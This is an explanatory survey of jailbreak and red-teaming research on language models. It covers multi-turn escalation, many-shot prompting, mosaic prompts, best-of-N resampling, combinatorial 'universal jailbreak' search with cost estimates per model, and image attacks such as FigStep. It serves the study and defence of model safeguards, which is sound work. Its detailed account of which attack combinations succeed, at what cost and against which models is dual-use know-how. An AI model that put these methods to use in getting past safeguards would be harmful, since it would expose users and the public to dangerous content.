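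Later work tries to extend refusals further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens and made prefilling less effective. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. If software inserts one in the middle of a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly indicates that the text is harmful, and the signal strengthens as the answer goes on. The model therefore seems to have information about the harm that its ordinary refusals don't use.

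### Long conversations

Some attacks develop over many messages. Suppose a parent tells a story-writing assistant to avoid anything frightening. A child asks for a forest, then for the forest at night, then for a noise among the trees. By the twentieth message the story includes a ghost, which the assistant would have declined to write at the start. Each request goes only a little beyond the story so far, and the assistant's earlier replies have become part of the text it is continuing.

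In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker imitates a history of compliance by filling a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this with 100 invented exchanges on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered 6.3% of 159 harmful requests, compared with 0.6% when they asked plainly. The effect was modest, and the method was more useful when combined with others.

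Attacks spread over several turns can succeed more often than single messages. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Single messages succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.2% of cases, and attacks over several turns in 11.2%. The figures were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

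Drift is probably only part of the reason. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite, by contrast, succeeded less often in conversations (28.9%) than in single messages (63.6%), which suggests that longer conversations don't always weaken refusals. The two tests also used different attacks, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Among the five conversational strategies that Conley and Chang compared, gradual escalation succeeded least often across all models (20.0%) and role play most often (29.9%). A conversation also lets an attacker rephrase a refused request and try again, which doesn't depend on drift.

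One fix is to train models against attacks that run over several rounds, as the MTSA method does. Conley and Chang did not test that method, but they tested 15 models without the filters that a finished product might add, and none resisted every conversational attack. The best result was 7.9%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

### Tasks in harmless-looking pieces

An attacker can also split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Suppose the bakery's bot must not reveal the recipe for its famous lemon cake. A customer opens three separate conversations and asks for a plain sponge, a lemon filling and a meringue topping. Each recipe is in any cookbook, so the bot has no reason to refuse. The customer then combines the three parts at home to make the cake.

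Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call these mosaic prompts in *LLM Censorship*. Their example is malicious software, whose parts can each be an ordinary function. They argue that a safeguard can check whether each answer is acceptable but has no access to the other pieces or the plan that connects them. They did not measure how often the method works.

To split a forbidden task into requests that a model will answer, an attacker has to know what the parts are. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this is a serious limit. A model will write out any letter of the alphabet, and a person could assemble those letters into any dangerous document, but only by knowing the document already. The method is therefore most useful to someone who understands the overall task but lacks the time or skill to do the parts. A novice would first have to get the plan, perhaps from the model itself.

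Better refusal training can't do much here, because a model that refused the pieces would also refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a sponge recipe. Looking for patterns across an account's conversations, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, is more promising.

### Asking again and again

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another attempt, because software usually picks each token with some randomness. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts is

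1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a refusal. But the probability of at least one success is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 95% over 3,000. If the developer cuts the success rate to one in 10,000, the probability over 1,000 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 30,000 attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

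Hughes and colleagues based an attack on this idea in December 2024. Their software made random changes to how a request was presented, sent it to the model and repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. The changes affected features such as capitalisation in text, lettering and layout in pictures of the request, and speed and pitch in recordings. The software did not use failed attempts to choose later changes. People reviewed every answer that the automatic grader had marked as harmful, and counted partial answers as successful attacks if the information was relevant.

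The table shows the share of the 159 requests for which at least one attempt worked, with up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (for audio, its real-time voice version) | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | No audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Sending each request once, unchanged, had worked on 0.6% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. The random changes contributed to the attack's success. With 500 text attempts, it succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as sending the unchanged request 500 times.

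A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to interrupt a harmful answer as it forms, reduced the attack's success but did not stop it. The success rate was 52% on a version of Llama 3 with this defence and 94% on the similar Llama 3.1 without it. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date. The way success grows with the number of attempts will probably hold for longer.

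That growth was slower than the formula predicts. The attack had broken 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 100 attempts per request, and 78% after 10,000. If every attempt on every request had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.5%, based on the first 100 attempts, and 10,000 attempts would break practically every request.

Some requests are much harder to get past a model's refusals than others, and Hughes and colleagues found that mostly the same ones were hard for different models. The easy requests succeed early, so most of the later attempts go into the hard ones. The wording of each attempt also matters. When the researchers took an altered text prompt that had worked once and sent it again, it worked 30% of the time on average, far more often than a fresh attempt would. The figure was 25% for images and 15% for audio. An attacker who finds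 a version that works can reuse it, but it will fail more often than it works.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fits the results better:

−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

ASR is the attack success rate, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a *b* of roughly 0.28. If the curve continued, raising the success rate from 78% to 95% would take about 300 times as many attempts, or some three million per request. Nobody has tested the curve that far. Within the tested range, the researchers predicted the final success rate from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A tester with a limited budget can therefore estimate what an attacker with a larger one would achieve.

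Adding many-shot jailbreaking to the random changes cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

### Whether smarter models refuse better

Making models more intelligent can close some of these gaps and open others. A smarter model should be better at recognizing a disguised request, and a model that reasons before it answers has time to detect where a conversation is heading. But a smarter model can also read more ciphers and follow more complicated instructions, which gives an attacker more methods to try. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 resisted some role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was vulnerable to complex combinations of attacks that the weaker model couldn't follow.

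The UK AI Security Institute compared models' science scores with their robustness and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude). This gives little support to the hope that more capable models will be harder to attack. The institute adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve too.

Conley and Chang's 2026 results are mixed on whether reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak. The best evidence that it does comes from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which they tested with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% for conversational attacks and from 34.2% to 24.0% for single messages. This comparison is cleaner than most because the rest of the test stayed the same. However, it is only one pair of results, and the model was still far from secure with reasoning on.

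Conversational attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, about twice the rate for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.6%). Among Anthropic's models, they succeeded slightly more often against the large Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%) than against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.5%), but with fewer than 500 attacks per model, this gap could easily be chance.

Comparisons between old and new models don't settle the question either, because a new model usually has new safety training as well as greater intelligence. GPT-6 Astra refused far more hostile hacking prompts than its predecessor, but the refusal rate doesn't show which change was responsible. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety tests, including those with fixed attacks, rise with general ability, while resistance to attacks that adapt to the model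 is much less closely linked to it. Greater intelligence may therefore help a model recognise a known trick without helping much against a person who changes the trick when it fails.

Reasoning probably helps some models, and developers have good reason to use it, but the evidence doesn't support waiting for smarter models to solve the problem.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

All of these repairs left some attacks working. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter that judges text by its meaning can be a perfect safeguard. They imagine a filter with a set of permitted texts. It passes on any text in the set and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

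Glukhov and colleagues first argue that no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and harmful. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, which states that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never deletes the user's files" is such a property. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also leaves open whether a filter could correctly judge nearly all the programs that people actually ask for.

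The next argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a customer and the bakery's bot share a code in which "The weather is lovely today" stands for the sourdough recipe. A filter that sees only the bot's reply can't tell whether it is a remark about the weather or a recipe. More generally, for any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. If the user might know that code, a filter that must block every disguised version of a forbidden text must also block the permitted one. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

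This argument relies on strong assumptions. The model must be able to apply any code accurately, and the filter must see only the reply. In practice, the user has to explain the code to the model somehow, and a filter that reads both sides of the conversation can look for the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result would not cover such a filter, although judging complicated instructions in the user's messages may lead back to the problem with programs. They also did not consider filters that read a model's internal signals. Finally, the argument requires the filter to treat every possible disguise as a real one, whereas an actual filter can go by what is likely, and most remarks about the weather, for example, are not coded messages.

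The last argument involves mosaic prompts. Suppose a filter is so strict that it permits only two replies, "yes" and "no". A computer stores text as a series of ones and zeros, so a user could ask in separate conversations whether the first digit of a forbidden answer is a one, whether the second is, and so on, and in principle recover the whole answer. The model would have to convert the text to digits reliably, and the filter would have to let the questions through. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 16,000 questions.

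Refusal training makes harmful answers improbable, but it normally doesn't make them impossible. Glukhov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if a model has any chance of producing a bad output, some prompt can make bad outputs as likely as one wants.

If these arguments are right, no developer can guarantee that a useful general-purpose model will never give a harmful answer. But the arguments don't show that attacks must be easy. Proving that a successful prompt exists doesn't establish how long it would take to find, and recovering a page through 16,000 questions is much less attractive than asking for it once. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detecting harmful content can make attacks harder, and they recommend combining it with ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and limiting what untrusted ones can do. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, since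 no program can recognise every malicious program, but companies still find it worth installing.

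## Choosing attackers: specialists, crowds and automated search

Even if every useful model has some prompt that breaks it, someone has to find that prompt. A bakery testing its ordering bot could hire a professional con artist, invite a hundred customers to try to break it, or run a program that sends it thousands of messages overnight. The con artist might invent a new trick, but the bakery has to pay for each hour he works. The customers might use a local name for a bun that the engineers have never heard. The program can send far more messages than the con artist or the customers, but only the kinds its programmer thought of.

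### People against programs

By 2024, the developers of several new defences for language models had reported attack success rates close to zero, mainly in tests with automated attacks that sent a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these defences with experienced human attackers instead. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which also sells red-teaming services.

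Each defence protected a version of Meta's Llama 3. The attackers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test questions. They used an ordinary chat window, couldn't see the model's internals and had 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of an answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer then checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third attacker tried. OpenAI's GPT-4o did a final check.

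The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the same requests, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. On the three defences where they tested both human and automated attacks, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried, though in a different set-up.

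Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one message. Li and colleagues published 537 successful jailbreaks containing 2,912 messages.

The comparison mixes the effect of using human attackers with the effect of conversation, because only the people could hold one. The programs also ran with default settings, and the researchers left out Crescendo, an attack that works over several messages, because its code wasn't available. But two of the six programs could read the model's parameters, which the people couldn't. The study is good evidence that a near-zero score against those programs was a poor guide to how well a model would resist a person. It is weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs in general, and both the programs and the models have changed since 2024.

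The programs were also a poor guide to where people would succeed. Automated attacks succeeded less often against CYGNET than against another of the defences, but people broke CYGNET more often than that other defence. Requests involving harassment or bullying were harder for the programs than for the people. A team that uses automated results to direct its human testers may therefore have them test the wrong things.

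### Expertise, incentives and strain

A skilled jailbreaker may still struggle with an unfamiliar subject. Li and colleagues also had their attackers try a different defence, which was meant to remove a model's dangerous knowledge of biology. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the half-hour limit too short, so the researchers dropped it, and the group spent 240 hours in total on 43 questions. The attackers beat the six programs combined by 25.6 percentage points. They succeeded less often than they had on HarmBench, although the two tests differed too much for a direct comparison. The researchers suspect that recovering very technical knowledge takes experience in the field. Judging whether a technical answer would work also takes expertise.

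A crowd can cover more subjects and ways of speaking than a small team. All of Li and colleagues' attackers were American or Canadian native English speakers with university degrees, so they would probably miss weaknesses that appear only in other languages. But a large crowd may contain few productive attackers, as Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022.

After testing more than 100 products, Microsoft's AI red team reported that simple hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). The team uses software to cover more ground, but argues that people must make some judgements, such as whether medical advice is dangerous, what counts as offensive in another culture, and how a reply might affect someone in distress.

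Red-teamers also see a lot of disturbing material. The Microsoft team recommends letting them step away when they need to and giving them mental-health support. This probably improves the testing too, because a tester who has read threats and abuse all day is likely to try fewer new ideas and check answers less carefully.

Attackers' motives affect what they look for. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models and found that many did it out of curiosity and for fun, and relied heavily on one another. Payment can change what attackers look for, because a bonus for every success encourages them to repeat a trick that works, while a prize for the best single finding encourages them to try something new.

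### How automated attackers work

The simplest red-teaming program sends prompts from a fixed library. This is cheap, and a team can run the same test on ten models, or on one model before and after an update. However, the library contains only attacks its makers knew about, and developers can train models to resist prompts that circulate widely.

Against a poorly defended model, a borrowed prompt may be enough. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, an attack found on social media worked unchanged. Another attack, based on an invented user with special authority, took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) studied better-known closed models in another FAR.AI report, *AI Security Leaderboard*. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch their models against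 them, so they kept the idea behind each prompt and wrote a new version.

Another kind of program uses one language model to attack another. Most chat models would refuse this job, so testers generally use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The attacker model might rewrite a request once to make it more persuasive. In an iterative attack, it reads each refusal and tries again. Tree search, a more elaborate version, writes several prompts at each step and keeps only the most promising. It needs a scorer to identify which replies are getting closer to a harmful answer. If the request involves chemistry, a scorer with poor chemistry knowledge may steer the search towards nonsense.

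Conley and Chang found that iterative attacks do not work better than single messages on every model, with Amazon's as an exception. On eight of the 15 models they tested, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points, so a team that uses only one kind could badly misjudge a model.

Some programs search for strings of characters that make a model comply, regardless of what the strings mean, so the results often look like gibberish. Early versions needed access to a model's parameters, so attackers developed strings on open-weight models and hoped they would also work on closed ones. This works less well now that companies train their models in more varied ways, according to Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Newer methods can search using only a closed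 model's replies, but each search takes many attempts and can be expensive.

### Automated attacks on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared several of these methods on Anthropic's models. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, began in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The programs worked from 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, including hate speech, copyright infringement and malicious software. When an automatic scorer marked an answer as harmful, five models from different companies judged it again, and Franco counted a success only if at least four agreed that it was harmful.

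The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting (only part of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, although the program tried six of them on every request. Franco concludes that attacks that adapt to the model's replies are far stronger than ones that don't. That is probably right for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but adaptation may not explain the whole advantage. A little over half of the tree search's successes on Fable 5 came in the first round, before the attacker model had much chance to learn from refusals, so part of the advantage may come from simply trying several freshly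 written prompts. Later rounds produced fewer successes and still cost money. Franco abandoned the repeated-rewriting attack on Fable 5.1 because of the expense.

Fable 5.1, the newer model, was much more vulnerable than Fable 5 to a single persuasive rewrite. This may be partly or wholly because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have been more persuasive. Franco points out that a better attacker wouldn't explain why tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show whether the attacker caused the difference.

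The models also differed in how often they replied. In the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 returned some text for 91% of attempts and Fable 5 for only 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on both (10.1% and 9.7%). Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's apparent advantage against tree search to empty replies. The distinction is useful to a developer who wants to know how well the model itself resists, but it matters less to an attacker, because an empty reply is no more useful than a refusal.

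Each model had different weak subjects. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often for phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where both Fable models were near zero. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Misinformation was one of Fable 5's few weak subjects, at 21.7%. A company that tested only for ransomware would think Fable 5.1 was a great improvement on Opus 4.8 and would miss its weakness on manipulation.

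The tests produced 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and more than 1,200 from each of the others. These are probably undercounts, because the five judges saw only the answers that the first scorer had flagged. No one has checked a large sample by hand. The results also depend on requiring four of the five judges to agree that an answer is harmful. If two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would look slightly weaker than Fable 5.1, although Fable 5 would still look strongest.

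### Random and expert combinations

The fixed disguises in Franco's study mostly came one at a time. Timm and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker combines them. They compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, running most of the tests in late June and mid-July 2026.

The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request, 21 add context or pressure, 17 change the form of the text, and six are follow-up messages. To get the bakery's secret sourdough recipe, for example, an attacker might write a fictional cookbook with one page left for the bot to complete. He could also claim to be the head baker, encode part of the text with a simple cipher, and ask for more detail after the first reply. The blocks allow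 more than 100 million valid combinations.

Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Both sets used the 23 request-carrying blocks about equally, so the red-teamer couldn't spend all 500 attempts on a favourite block, but could fill in the rest of each combination with whatever tended to work in practice. All messages, including follow-ups, were fixed in advance, so none of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

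The test questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests for each domain. Half of them asked for specific technical information without mentioning a motive, and the other half were openly harmful. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four.
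2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

The first stage loses few good attacks. A combination that works on three quarters of all requests has about a 97% chance of working on at least four out of eight.

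| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The totals understate how much the red-teamer helped, because the expert set was half the size of the random one. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

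The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Biology was the best-defended domain for Grok and Gemini, and random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either. Expert combinations had produced ten such jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other domains. Gleave, like Davies, thinks biology is better defended partly because companies have concentrated on it.

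Timm and colleagues found no jailbreaks for Fable 5, while Franco's programs got 620 harmful answers from it, partly because the two studies counted different things. Franco counted individual answers on any of 55 subjects, including misinformation and insults, while FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks for weapons or hacking. An attack that produces a single piece of propaganda would count only in Franco's study. Franco's programs could also rewrite their prompts after a refusal.

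In both studies, fixed attacks rarely worked on Anthropic's models. Franco concludes that disguises such as ciphers are no longer a viable attack on the best models, but FAR.AI's results suggest that whether disguises work depends on which company made the model and what else is in the prompt. Gleave says almost none of the techniques work alone.

### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The researchers calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on random search for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok, that implies a total of about $3,700 for 63 jailbreaks.

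*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, overstates what the $58 attack on Grok achieved, describing it as drawing out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it is universal in just one of the five domains, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for cyber alone, which is an average for that domain.

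An average has other problems as a measure of security. An attacker usually needs one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. And if all 63 jailbreaks were small variations on one trick, the model would have one weakness rather than 63. The researchers therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests combinations in random order, gives each a quick check, and runs a longer test only on those that pass:

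cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × *M* × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *K*₁ is the number of requests in the quick check (8), *K* is the number in the full test (103), and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the quick check. *M* is the expected number of combinations the attacker goes through before one passes both tests. *R* is at least 1 and is larger when the successful combinations resemble one another.

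The quick check saves a lot of money. If 5% of combinations pass it, the attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination on average, instead of 103.

With this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found nothing. Without the quick check, the cost would rise to as much as $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. In the many other settings the researchers tried, Grok was still always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

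The $14,000 lower bound assumes that working combinations exist but are so rare that the tests had a 5% chance of missing them all. The bound is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show which is more secure. It applies only to random search through these 67 blocks.

All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and test questions. They cover payments for using the models, but not the work of collecting 67 techniques or the salary of the red-teamer who did better than random search. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

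### Objections to the leaderboard

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair criticism of the totals. Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant and contained the kinds of harmful information requested, but not that the information was correct or would help an attacker. The criticism does less to explain the gap between companies, since all four models faced the same combinations and requests, and the same graders judged their answers.

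The gap is more convincing because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted even though they ran with less reasoning than the other two in the first stage, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. The true totals for Grok and Gemini may also be higher, because the automatic graders rarely counted a harmless answer as a success but missed about 24% of the real successes in a sample that people had labelled.

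FAR.AI paid two outside firms to have specialists review the technical questions. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about other subjects, where a dangerous procedure is less likely to look like an industrial one. But when the researchers asked the four models to label the requests, the models classed nearly all of them as harmful.

FAR.AI also does paid work for companies of the kind it ranks. Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, it charges commercial AI developers market rates and may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models. It limits income from these developers to 10% of its revenue, refuses agreements that would stop it from commenting on public models, and promises to disclose when paid work has informed its research. In the leaderboard report, FAR.AI thanks the two firms that reviewed the questions and mentions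 no payment from a developer.

FAR.AI shares some of its results with developers so that they can fix problems. It sent the four companies an unredacted version of the leaderboard report before publication and asked for factual corrections. In earlier research, described in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups. Later versions did this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Such contact could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a company, but it also lets the evaluator see whether its findings lead to fixes.

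### How much depends on creativity

The red-teamer found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did, but mostly in the same domains. Timm and colleagues ranked ten cases, the five domains for Grok and the five for Gemini, by how often attacks succeeded. Random and expert combinations produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The researchers conclude that expert guidance made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not reveal different ones.

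Much of the red-teamer's skill was knowing what to leave out. The five blocks the red-teamer favoured most, compared with random search, had all raised the success rate in the random tests too. Five others the red-teamer avoided had made little difference or made attacks worse. A program could probably learn this part of the job by keeping the blocks that worked in the first thousand results.

The expert combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains. Gleave thinks people are better at recognising patterns that will work widely, while automated search tends to find something that happens to work in only one domain. A simpler explanation is that the red-teamer used stronger blocks, which would help in any domain.

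The correlation is weaker evidence about creativity than it may seem. It comes from only ten cases, each covering a whole domain, so two attackers could both find Grok's safeguards against chemical weapons weak while exploiting different flaws in them. In Li and colleagues' study, where people could write whatever they liked, automated results predicted human ones poorly. The red-teamer and the software in FAR.AI's study used the same blocks, which may partly explain the close match between their results.

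For the same reason, the study can't show whether experts invent new kinds of attack. FAR.AI's red-teamer had to build attacks from a fixed set of 67 blocks, and could not add another block or change an attack after seeing a refusal. Comparing these attacks with random combinations can show whether the red-teamer knows which blocks work well together, but not whether they could invent a new block or improve an attack after a refusal.

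The models that resisted every fixed combination provide better evidence. Gleave says a determined expert can break Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, but that it takes weeks. Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on Anthropic's classifiers, and he says attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. The successful attacks may not have been wholly new, since patience and feedback may explain some of them, but random combinations of known tricks would probably have failed against these systems.

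People can also use their creativity to write better attack programs. The institute's researchers developed an automated attack called boundary point jailbreaking, which searches for a way past a closed system's safeguards without access to its internals. Gleave thinks the most powerful approach is to get most of the way with something like social engineering, then use an automated search to make the attack reliable.

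The creativity an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on the target. In July 2026, someone with FAR.AI's software could succeed against Grok 4.5 with random combinations and a few hundred dollars, but would probably have had to think of something outside the 67 blocks to succeed against Fable 5. A red team with a limited budget could start with cheap random combinations and save most of its experts' time for the models and domains where those fail.

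## Testing images, documents and screens

A red team that tests a model only with typed prompts misses the other ways a request can arrive. Someone who wants the bakery's secret sourdough recipe could upload a photograph of a handwritten request, or plant a message on a web page the bot will read. Most research on such attacks concerns images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogued 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that accept several kinds of input. Of these, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

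### How a picture becomes numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and a computer stores each pixel as three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore consists of 150,528 numbers. A language model can't use these directly, because it works on tokens, and it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers called a vector. Many models convert the picture in four steps:

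1. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares. If each square is 14 pixels wide, a picture of this size gives 256 squares.
2. A neural network called an image encoder turns each square into a vector. It also compares the squares, so the vector for half a letter can reflect the rest of the word.
3. A smaller network, the connector, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens.
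4. Software puts the converted vectors in the sequence beside the tokens of the typed message, and the language model writes its reply in the usual way.

A model can process a picture of text without first transcribing it. It can usually read the words "lemon cake" in a photograph, but the vectors it gets from the image differ from those for the typed words. Refusal training on typed requests makes the model likely to refuse after certain sequences of text tokens. This training protects against a photographed request only if the image's vectors have a similar effect in the model's later layers.

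Developers can add pictures to the refusal training, but they have far more text examples. They also often reuse an encoder already trained on a large collection of images. Jain and colleagues point out that such an encoder keeps its weaknesses, so a picture altered to fool an ordinary image classifier may also mislead the language model.

Researchers generally find that safety training is strongest for text. In *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested three small open-weight models with requests in 13 categories. The models gave harmful answers to 5% to 6% of plainly typed requests, and to 25% to 30% of requests made with pictures that combined an illustration of the subject and some written text. The illustration may have contributed to the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving words into a picture. Pictures also don't always help an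 attacker, since the random changes that Hughes and colleagues tried in 2024 worked less often on pictures of a request than on typed text.

### Words shown as a picture

The simplest image attack puts the forbidden request in a picture instead of the typed message. A customer might photograph a card with the words "secret sourdough recipe" and type a harmless question about it. A filter that checks only typed text would find nothing to block, but the model can read the card. FigStep, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way.

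FigStep had been public for three years when Zhang and colleagues tried it on two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in September and October 2026. They ran each test five times and had another model, GPT-6, judge the answers. FigStep succeeded on 17.25% of requests with GPT-5.6 and 19.71% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, these figures provide little information about weapons. The 13 categories include malicious software and physical harm, but also financial advice, legal opinions and political lobbying, topics on which many people would not mind getting an answer. No person checked the judge's decisions in the main results, and the researchers did not test any of Anthropic's models.

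This is probably the easiest image weakness to fix, because a developer can turn the typed examples from refusal training into pictures and train on those. The fix may be narrow, as fixes for typed jailbreaks often are. A model that has learned to refuse a request printed on a card might still answer the same request in untidy handwriting.

### Harmless words with a harmless picture

A customer uploads a photograph of the bakery's famous lemon cake and types, "How do I make this?" The customer is asking for the secret recipe, though the photograph and the question would each be fine in almost any other combination. Extracting text from the photograph wouldn't help, because it contains none. A safeguard has to interpret the photograph and the question together to recognize the request.

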